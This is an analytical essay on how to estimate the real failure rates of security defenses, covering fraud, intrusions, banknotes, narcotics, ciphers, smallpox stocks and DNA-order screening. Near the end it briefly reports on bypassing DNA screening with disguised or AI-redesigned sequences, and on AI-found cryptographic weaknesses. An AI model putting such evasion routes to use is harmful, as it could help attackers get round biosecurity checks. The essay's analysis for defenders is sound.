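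In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Alarms went off, but guards were used to false alarms, and a security camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. The activists did not get inside the building, which would have been much harder.

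### Why there has been no nuclear terrorism

No terrorist is known to have set off a nuclear weapon. An attacker would need to get enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, build a working bomb, and deliver it without being caught. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both wanted nuclear weapons and failed to get them, which is good evidence that this is difficult. The scarcity of the material probably matters a great deal, because even the largest known seizures contained far less than a bomb needs.

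The record does not show that guards or accounts would stop nearly every attempt. Few groups are known to have tried seriously, so there could be few failures even if these defenses miss a large share of attempts. Some bomb material could also be missing, since plants failed to notice most of the thefts in the table and accounts at large plants cannot rule out the loss of several kilograms.

Dirty bombs are a useful comparison. Thieves have taken radioactive sources hundreds of times, many are still missing, and investigators have managed to buy more. Yet no terrorist is known to have set off a dirty bomb. Security alone cannot explain this, so most of the thieves probably wanted something else, such as a vehicle or scrap metal, and few people who wanted a dirty bomb seriously tried to make one.

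## Successful attacks that nobody records

Defenders usually know which attacks they stopped, because a blocked payment or a seized parcel leaves a record. They learn of a successful attack only if somebody notices and reports it. Spies and thieves try to prevent that, so the most skillful attacks are the most likely to be missing from the statistics. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) uses the term "dark figure" for all crimes missing from the statistics.

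Unrecorded successful attacks make defenses look more reliable than they are. Suppose a bank stops 900 frauds in a year and learns of 100 that succeeded. Its records show a stop rate of 90%. If another 400 frauds succeeded without anyone noticing, the bank stopped only 64% of 1,400 attempts, but its records would still show 90%.

Unrecorded successes can distort the measured miss rate more when a defense seems nearly perfect. If a bank stopped 900 frauds and knew of only one that succeeded, its miss rate would appear to be about 0.1%. If another nine had succeeded unnoticed, the true rate would be about ten times as high.

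### Asking the victims

Victim surveys ask a random sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over about the previous 12 months. Britain's Office for National Statistics used it to estimate 4.5 million frauds for the year to June 2026. The national reporting service, Report Fraud, directly received 348,944 reports that year, or about one for every 13 estimated frauds.

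Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, also passed on about 406,000 offences and a million information reports. These cover fraud against their member companies, so they don't fill the gap in the survey's count. The number from UK Finance rose by 79% in a year, mainly because its members became more involved, while the survey's estimate rose by 11%.

Banks hear about far more fraud than the police do. They recorded just over 4 million cases across the UK in 2025, compared with the survey's 2.8 million bank and credit account frauds in England and Wales. The counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that banks miss few card frauds. Victims have a good reason to tell their bank, because it may refund them. In the survey for the year to March 2025, victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of the roughly 3 million frauds that involved a loss, according to ONS.

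Surveys miss some crimes too. The Crime Survey leaves out businesses and people living in care homes, student halls and prisons. ONS reports that the survey's preliminary response rate for the year to March 2026 was 48%, and people who decline an interview may have had different experiences from those who accept. Biderman (1967), in *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence*, found that early American surveys had difficulty measuring crime because crimes were infrequent and often not very memorable to their victims. Surveys also can't count frauds that victims haven't noticed. De Castelbajac (2014), in *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime*, describes how some of the people who popularized the term "dark figure" in England used it to argue against victim surveys.

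The US Federal Trade Commission uses complaints to estimate the losses that people don't report. FTC (2025) relies on a study that compared the customers named in nine of the agency's cases with the people who had complained about the same companies. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The agency applied these rates to the losses reported in 2024. It also made a lower estimate by assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained.

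| Loss per person | Reported losses | Estimated total, higher | Estimated total, lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| All losses | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The higher total is six times the lower one, entirely because of the assumption about large losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study provides no direct evidence on the people who account for 93% of the money reported lost.

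The uncertainty about unreported fraud has not shrunk since. People over 60 reported losing more than $3 billion in 2025, and the FTC estimated their true losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The Consumer Federation of America estimated in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that Americans of all ages lost over seven times what people reported to the FBI. GAO recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

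### Random inspection

Drug analysts estimate how much got through by subtracting seizures from production, but most defenders have no comparable total for attacks. They can instead thoroughly examine a random sample of the items they would normally let pass.

A hypothetical port receives 100,000 containers. Officers search the 500 most suspicious and find contraband in 100. That success rate is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the other 99,500 contain contraband. The officers then search 1,000 of those at random and find contraband in 5, which implies about 500 were missed. The targeted searches therefore caught only about 17% of the contraband containers. This estimate is rough because it relies on just five random finds, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 38%.

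US border officers have used this method by thoroughly inspecting a random selection of travelers they would otherwise have let in. According to a 2007 GAO report, officers turned away more than 200,000 inadmissible foreigners in the 2006 fiscal year. Customs and Border Protection estimated that several thousand inadmissible people and other violators still entered through official crossings. These two numbers do not show what share of smugglers officers stopped, because many of the people turned away may just have had the wrong papers.

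In the Montréal antivirus trial, researchers checked every laptop instead of a sample. The product detected 95 threats, and the researchers' monthly searches found another 20 that it had missed. But even a thorough check finds only what the inspectors can recognize, so some successful attacks may remain uncounted.

Random inspection also helps little when attacks are very rare. If one container in a million held a weapon, officers would have to search about 3 million at random to have a 95% chance of finding one.

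### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of crimes. Let n1 be the number of attacks that one search finds, n2 the number that another finds, and m the number that both find (not the miss rate). The second search finds a share m/n1 of the attacks on the first list. If it finds the same share of all N attacks, then n2/N = m/n1, so N = n1·n2/m.

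For example, one auditor finds 60 frauds in a company's accounts and another finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 frauds. The auditors found 80 different frauds between them, so they missed about 20.

The formula assumes that the auditors match their lists correctly, that no new frauds appear between the two searches, and that a fraud being on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This last assumption, independence, is the hardest to satisfy, for the same reason that layers of defense fail together. If half of 100 frauds are easy to find and half are hard, and each auditor finds 90% of the easy ones but 10% of the hard ones, each will find 50. About 41 will be on both lists, and the formula will give an estimate of 61. The auditors will believe they missed two frauds when they missed 41.

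Two antivirus engines that overlook the same files would make the estimate too low. If the two searches concentrate on different places, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

In 2014, Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the UK Home Office, applied a version of the method to modern slavery. Police, charities and other bodies had recorded 2,744 potential victims in 2013. From the overlaps among their lists, Silverman estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in total. Comparing more than two lists allows for some kinds of dependence between them, but other researchers have since argued that the assumptions were too doubtful for the estimate to be reliable. The estimate could still miss victims who had no chance of appearing on any list.

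### Intrusions discovered months later

Many successful attacks enter the statistics late because they take time to discover. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers computer network intrusions that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median time before discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

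Organizations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, heard about it from an outside organization in 34%, and heard from the attacker in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, but a spy has no reason to reveal an intrusion.

Such delays make recent figures look too good. If the median delay is 122 days, a company that counts espionage intrusions on December 31 will have found fewer than half of those that began after the end of August. Intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. If attackers began 100 of those a year, about 108 would be under way and undiscovered at any time. Mandiant also warns that many organizations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a long intrusion, they may be unable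 to tell how the attacker got in or what was taken.

Even these delays may be underestimates, since the data include only intrusions that somebody has found. Better defenses can also raise the median. A company that uncovers an intruder after three years adds a very long delay that would be absent from the statistics if it had never looked.

### What a run without failures proves

A defender may run many tests and record no misses. If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is roughly 3/n. After n tests without a miss, the defender can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three."

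| Tests without a failure | Miss rate could still be as high as | Successes this would allow in 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.3% | 343 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 |
| 2.4 million | 1.25 in a million | 0.01 |

The first row has as many tests as the 2015 airport audit. Even if officers had stopped every test item instead of missing 67, the results would have been compatible with hundreds of successful attacks in 8,000 attempts.

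The last row shows the number of tests needed to meet the 1% target. Running one test a minute, day and night, would take more than four and a half years. A single miss would raise the number needed to about 3.8 million.

Against an adaptive adversary, even that many tests may not be enough, because the rule assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests. Suppose a checkpoint stops every known kind of weapon but always misses one new kind. Testers who use only the known kinds will never record a failure, however long they continue, but an attacker who discovers the new kind will get through every time. Attackers may also learn from the defense during testing, so the earliest results may be out of date before testing ends.

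The same rule applies to years without a disaster. After 25 years with no attack like those of September 11, it gives an upper limit of about 12% on the yearly chance of one, if that chance has stayed constant. This limits how often attacks succeed but not the miss rate, because there may have been few attempts. If the number of attackers rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the 25-year record would be compatible with an average of more than one such attack a year from then on.

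### Attacks that cannot stay hidden

Fraud, espionage and smuggling can succeed without anybody noticing. So can the theft of nuclear material, when the missing amount is smaller than the margin of error in a plant's inventory. But people notice when a bomb destroys a building, so almost no successful bombings go unrecorded.

A biological attack may be harder to recognize. In 1984, members of a religious movement in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials initially blamed food handlers. The attack came to light about a year later, after the movement's leader publicly accused some of its members. An attack that killed millions would prompt far more investigation, but people might still mistake it for a natural epidemic at first.

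For bombings, the uncounted cases are mostly failures. A bomber may see guards at the entrance, turn back and throw the bomb away. Others give up during planning. In 2003, an Al-Qaeda recruit named Iyman Faris scouted the Brooklyn Bridge, hoping to cut its cables, and decided the plan was unlikely to work because of the bridge's security and structure. He sent his contacts a coded message that "the weather is too hot". The public knows about this only because investigators caught him. People who give up during planning don't count as having made an attempt, so stop rates leave out the defense's success in deterring them.

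When failed attacks go unrecorded, a defense looks worse than it is. Suppose the police know of ten attempted bombings. Guards stopped five, and the other five succeeded, so the stop rate appears to be 50%. If guards also turned back another 40 bombers and nobody recorded it, they stopped 45 of 50 attempts, or 90%.

Some statistics omit both successful and failed attacks. Of the 421,031 fraud reports in 2024 from Americans known to be 60 or older, about 74% mentioned no loss of money, according to the FTC. Most victims never complain, and people who hang up on a suspicious caller have even less reason to. The share of scams that older people resist could therefore be higher or lower than 74%, depending on which group is less likely to report.

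When only the failures go uncounted, the count of successes is still correct. In the bombing example, five bombs went off whether there were 10 attempts or 50. Forecasting that explosions would double if attempts doubled requires neither the number of attempts nor the miss rate. But the error matters when somebody multiplies the apparent miss rate by a separate estimate of how many people will attack. With 8,000 attempts, the apparent rate of 50% would mean 4,000 explosions, while the true rate of 10% would mean 800.

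## Defenses that have come close to perfect

In 2025, authorities found only 14 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in circulation. Modern cryptography, the controls on international trade in legal narcotics, and the security around the last stocks of smallpox virus also have very low known failure rates. In all four cases, defenders check for something that only an authorized source should be able to provide, such as a permit or a secret key. Airport screeners and spam filters have the harder job of recognizing a threat among things they normally let through. But some of the four failure rates are also low in large part because few people have tried to defeat the defense, or because a success would be hard to notice.

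### Counterfeit banknotes

Authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before, according to Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). In 2024, there were 18 counterfeits per million genuine notes, according to its *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025). The ECB found that €20 and €50 notes made up about 80% of the 2025 counterfeits. Based on its breakdown by denomination, the 2025 counterfeits had a total face value of about €23 million.

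The rate of 14 per million compares counterfeits with genuine notes, so it is not a miss rate, which would measure the share of attempts to pass fake notes that succeed. If shops accepted nine out of ten forged notes and banks caught them all later, forgers would succeed 90% of the time, but the rate would stay low as long as they printed few notes. The count also leaves out counterfeits that nobody has noticed and those that a shopkeeper refused and handed back.

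Central banks probably find most counterfeits eventually, because notes keep returning to banks, whose machines check them. The public can also check a note by feeling it, looking at it and tilting it. If forgers learn to copy a design well, the central bank can issue a new one.

A government with enough skilled labor can still produce convincing forgeries. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany made concentration camp prisoners forge British notes. The Bank of England stopped issuing notes of £10 and above in 1943 and did not bring back the £10 note until 1964.

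### Legal narcotics

Factories legally make large amounts of morphine, oxycodone and other drugs that addicts and dealers want. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors three UN drug treaties, says that diversion of these drugs into illegal markets is "very low" and that diversion of psychotropic substances, such as sedatives and stimulants, has "virtually stopped" (UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026)).

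Each government estimates how much of each narcotic its hospitals, pharmacies and researchers will need in a year. The International Narcotics Control Board confirms the estimate, or makes one for governments that can't, and the estimate limits how much the country may manufacture and import. A company that wants to import a drug needs an authorization from its own government. The exporting government must check that the authorization is genuine before it lets the shipment leave. Afterward, the Board compares the two countries' trade figures and asks about any difference.

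The history of psychotropic drugs is good evidence that these permits work. In the 1970s and 1980s, the treaties required no permits for most of these drugs, and traffickers diverted many of them from legal trade. The UN then asked governments to require permits for them too, and all the major trading countries did. The INCB report for 2024 mentions only one identified case of diversion from international trade in recent years.

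Governments also notify each other before they export precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. They monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment*. In March of that year, the system stopped three tons of a chemical that had come under international control only three months earlier. The shipment could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The world's legal factories made 2.6 tons in 2023, so if the system had missed this one shipment, the fentanyl made from it could have matched a year of legal production.

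The Board's accounts have gaps that could hide some diversion. By November 2024, a quarter of governments had not sent their narcotics statistics for 2023, though most of the big producers and consumers had. The Board had also asked 114 governments about 745 discrepancies in the previous year's trade in psychotropic drugs, and only 65 had replied. Countries that explained discrepancies in the narcotics trade mostly blamed clerical errors, but the Board can't tell an error from a theft when a government doesn't reply.

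Drugs are easier to divert after they reach patients. In the Federal Register (2025), the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimates how much of five opioids people will divert in 2026. It adds the thefts and losses that companies report to an estimate based on three warning signs in prescription records: patients who see three or more prescribers in 90 days, very high doses, and payment in cash. The table compares the totals with the production limits in DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026).

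| | Hydrocodone | Oxycodone |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or lost in the supply chain | 19 kg | 44 kg |
| Suspicious prescriptions | 125 kg | 303 kg |
| Production limit | 26,978 kg | 50,238 kg |
| Estimated diversion as a share of the limit | 0.53% | 0.69% |

Thefts and losses alone come to less than 0.1% of the limit. Prescriptions account for almost seven eighths of the estimated diversion, but that part of the estimate is much less certain. Patients objected that people also change doctors because their doctor retires, or pay cash because they have lost their insurance. The DEA replied that such cases would be too few to matter much.

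DEA's method could also make the estimate much too low. As DEA describes it, the method multiplies total sales by the share of the whole population that received a suspicious prescription. If one person in ten took an opioid and one in 200 had a suspicious prescription, 5% of opioid patients would have suspicious prescriptions, but the method would count only 0.5% of sales. It also misses pills that patients with ordinary prescriptions sell or give away. In a 2024 US survey, 49.9% of people who misused prescription painkillers had got them from a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, and 43.7% from a doctor, pharmacy or other health care source (Filter's *SAMHSA's National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*).

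The Board's claim is therefore well supported for international trade but not for prescribing. The estimates system compares shipments with the need a government declares, so it can't detect doctors who prescribe too much. Legal world production of oxycodone rose to 138 tons in 2013, during the American opioid epidemic.

### Ciphers and the systems around them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has at least 2^128 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. AES would easily meet the 1% target against 8,000 attackers a year if guessing were the only way in, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

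Attackers have occasionally broken widely used cryptographic algorithms. DES, an older American encryption standard, had keys so short that a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days in 1998. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used a known weakness in the MD5 algorithm to pass itself off as Microsoft software.

Intruders more often bypass encryption than break its mathematics. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued themselves a certificate for Google. Browsers accepted it, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a programming error that let strangers read memory, sometimes including keys, from the servers of roughly half a million websites. Other intruders trick users into giving away their passwords. No count of all these attempts exists, so nobody can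 calculate a miss rate for encryption in use.

AI has recently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new generation of digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES result is subtler and experts have to examine it.

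The findings announced in December are more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed", and the labs consider them no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both labs plan to move their own systems to these methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

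Outsiders can't yet judge how bad the weaknesses are, because the labs have not named the affected methods. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but it and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, takes the labs' statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming. The public may be safe for now because the attacks need a lot of computing power, or only because few people know about them, in which case the safety could end as soon as another laboratory makes the same discovery.

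The findings also show that a clean record is weak evidence that a method is secure. Cryptographers trust a method after many experts have tried and failed to break it, but those experts did not have the AI systems of 2026. A spy who found the weaknesses earlier would have kept quiet. Germany relied on its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War while the Allies read many of the messages, and the public learned of this only in the 1970s.

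If a practical attack on a mathematical weakness in an encryption method became public, everyone using that method would be exposed until they replaced it. Replacing it would not protect messages that spies had already copied. Some systems now combine an older method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. This is one of the better cases for multiplying the miss rates of layers, because the two methods rely on different mathematics.

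Green is fairly optimistic about the timing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that the world is already moving to new methods, so AI can test them before people depend on them. The exception would be if AI undermined all the hard problems that these methods rely on.

### Smallpox stocks

The main form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since 1984, only two collections of the virus have been authorized, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one now held at Vector, a laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO teams inspect both, and nobody is known to have stolen virus from either.

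In 1978, before the stocks were consolidated, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Investigators never settled how the virus reached her. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, later said that the program had produced smallpox by the ton. If so, the greatest danger came from a government authorized to keep the virus.

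In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed vials labeled as smallpox. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, and tests found live virus in at least two. There is no sign that anyone misused them. But the official list of places with smallpox had been wrong for three decades, and the guards and inspectors at the two repositories could not have discovered the error.

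It may now be possible to make smallpox without a sample of the virus. In 2018, Canadian scientists described in a paper how they had made horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. They spent about $100,000. Smallpox's genetic sequence is public, so guarding the freezers in Atlanta and Koltsovo can't fully control access to the virus.

### Few misses or few attempts

Of the four defenses, only cryptography has a public record of many skilled attempts to break it. Researchers compete to break new methods and publish what they find, so decades without a practical attack on AES are evidence of its strength. That evidence covers only the kinds of attack that people have tried.

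The smallpox record is mostly evidence that few people have tried to steal the virus. It has no market, and a thief would need a way into a heavily guarded laboratory and the skill to grow the virus. Even 42 years without a known theft are statistically compatible with a yearly chance of theft as high as 7%.

Traffickers also have less reason to steal legal narcotics than they once did. INCB (2026) notes that synthetic drugs are potent, relatively easy to make and easy to hide, and that criminals exploit gaps in the controls on the ingredients. A gang that can make fentanyl by the kilogram has little need to steal it from a pharmaceutical company. DEA expects people to divert only 105 grams of legal fentanyl in the United States in 2026. Diversion of legal drugs can therefore fall while the supply of illegal ones grows.

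No one knows how often people try to spend counterfeit euro notes, but the number is probably small compared with the roughly 30 billion notes in circulation. A forger needs equipment and people to spend the notes, and each time they spend one, they risk arrest to gain at most its face value. Low profits keep the number of attempts down even if many shops would accept a fake.

### What the four defenses have in common

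The table compares the four defenses on six conditions that might explain their low failure rates.

| Condition | Euro notes | Narcotics in trade | Ciphers | Smallpox stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input or single chokepoint | Central banks issue all notes | Permits | The secret key | Two repositories |
| Few people with access | No | Partly | Yes, for each key | Yes |
| A check much cheaper than forgery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
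| Quick feedback | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Low reward for attackers | Partly | No | No | Yes, for money |
| Reversible harm | Mostly | No | No | No |

All four defenses were chosen because they seem to work, so a condition they share might have nothing to do with their success. Looking at defenses that met the same condition and still failed helps check whether it matters.

Only the chokepoint appears in every column, but an attacker can deceive whoever controls it. In 1925, the Portuguese swindler Artur Alves dos Reis used forged contracts to persuade the Bank of Portugal's British printer to produce at least 200,000 extra 500-escudo notes. Examining the paper or ink could not have exposed them, because they came from the genuine plates. Investigators eventually found notes with duplicate serial numbers.

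Limiting access does not stop somebody who already has it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had passed security checks.

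Defenders have a big advantage when they can check something much faster than attackers can forge it. A computer can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second, while forging one should take longer than the age of the universe. But attackers will avoid the check if they can, as American card thieves did by using the magnetic stripe instead of the chip.

Quick feedback seems to help less than one might expect. Banks hear about most card fraud soon after it happens, yet British banks failed to stop about 30% of attempted unauthorised fraud by value. Ciphers and smallpox stocks have good records despite very slow feedback, though that slowness may mean some failures have not been discovered yet.

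Even a low reward can attract attackers if they can repeat a small success cheaply. Britain's old round pound coin was worth only £1 to a forger, but in 2014 the Royal Mint estimated that about 3% of those in circulation were fake, more than 2,000 times the rate for euro notes. Hardly anybody examines a coin before accepting it. In 2017, Britain replaced it with a twelve-sided coin much harder to copy.

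When defenders can undo the harm from an attack, they can tolerate misses more easily, but the misses don't become rarer. Email providers can delete a message after delivering it, yet one filter in Virus Bulletin's May 2026 test missed 32% of spam. Defenders may even accept more misses when they can undo the damage, because they have less reason to pay for a better defense.

The best-supported combination is a chokepoint with a check that is easy to run and that attackers can't bypass. The defender can then refuse everything that lacks a valid key or permit, without having to recognize each new kind of attack. This works only if legitimate users can easily get permission, and it does not protect against people who misuse their permission.

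### AI models and DNA orders

An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers meets some of these conditions. Every request passes through the developer, which can close accounts and improve safeguards for all users at once. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on cryptography. But the developer usually has to judge whether a request is harmful, as a spam filter judges an email, because it has no simple check like the one that protects banknotes.

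Almost none of the conditions hold once people can download the model. Copies cost practically nothing, anyone can run one without permission, and the developer can no longer monitor or recall them. Chips for training the most advanced models are scarce, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Nobody could expect to track every copy of a file, since even smallpox vials sat forgotten in a storage room for 60 years.

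The physical steps that misuse still requires are easier to control. Someone who wants to make a virus from its published sequence needs DNA, which most people would have to order from a company. Many companies check orders against a database of dangerous genes and investigate the customer if they find a match. The check is cheap, and the company can refuse the order before shipping anything.

In tests, this screening has been far from perfect. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 companies disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them, a miss rate of 95% (95% confidence interval about 82% to 99%). The pieces were legal to sell, so some companies may have noticed what they were and trusted the customer. A real attacker would have found it harder to look trustworthy, but would have needed only one company to ship.

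The software has improved since then. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants whose genes looked different from the originals. Some screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work. This was a computer exercise, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

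A 3% miss rate is good for such a difficult test, but it is more than 20,000 times too high to meet the 1% target against 8,000 attempts a year. Incomplete coverage is probably the bigger problem. In 2025, no federal law required American companies in general to screen their orders. An executive order in May of that year gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the screening rules for federally funded buyers, and the office missed the deadline. An attacker can order from any company that doesn't screen, however good the software is elsewhere. An attacker could also bypass the companies by using a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory.

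Governments could regulate DNA orders more like narcotics by requiring a permit for risky sequences and making every seller check it. Sellers would then have to refuse an unlicensed buyer even if the order looked harmless to a reviewer. They would still need software to recognize which sequences require a permit, so disguised orders would remain a problem. Requiring a permit for all synthetic DNA would solve this problem but burden many thousands of ordinary researchers, and it would not stop a licensed scientist who wanted to cause harm.
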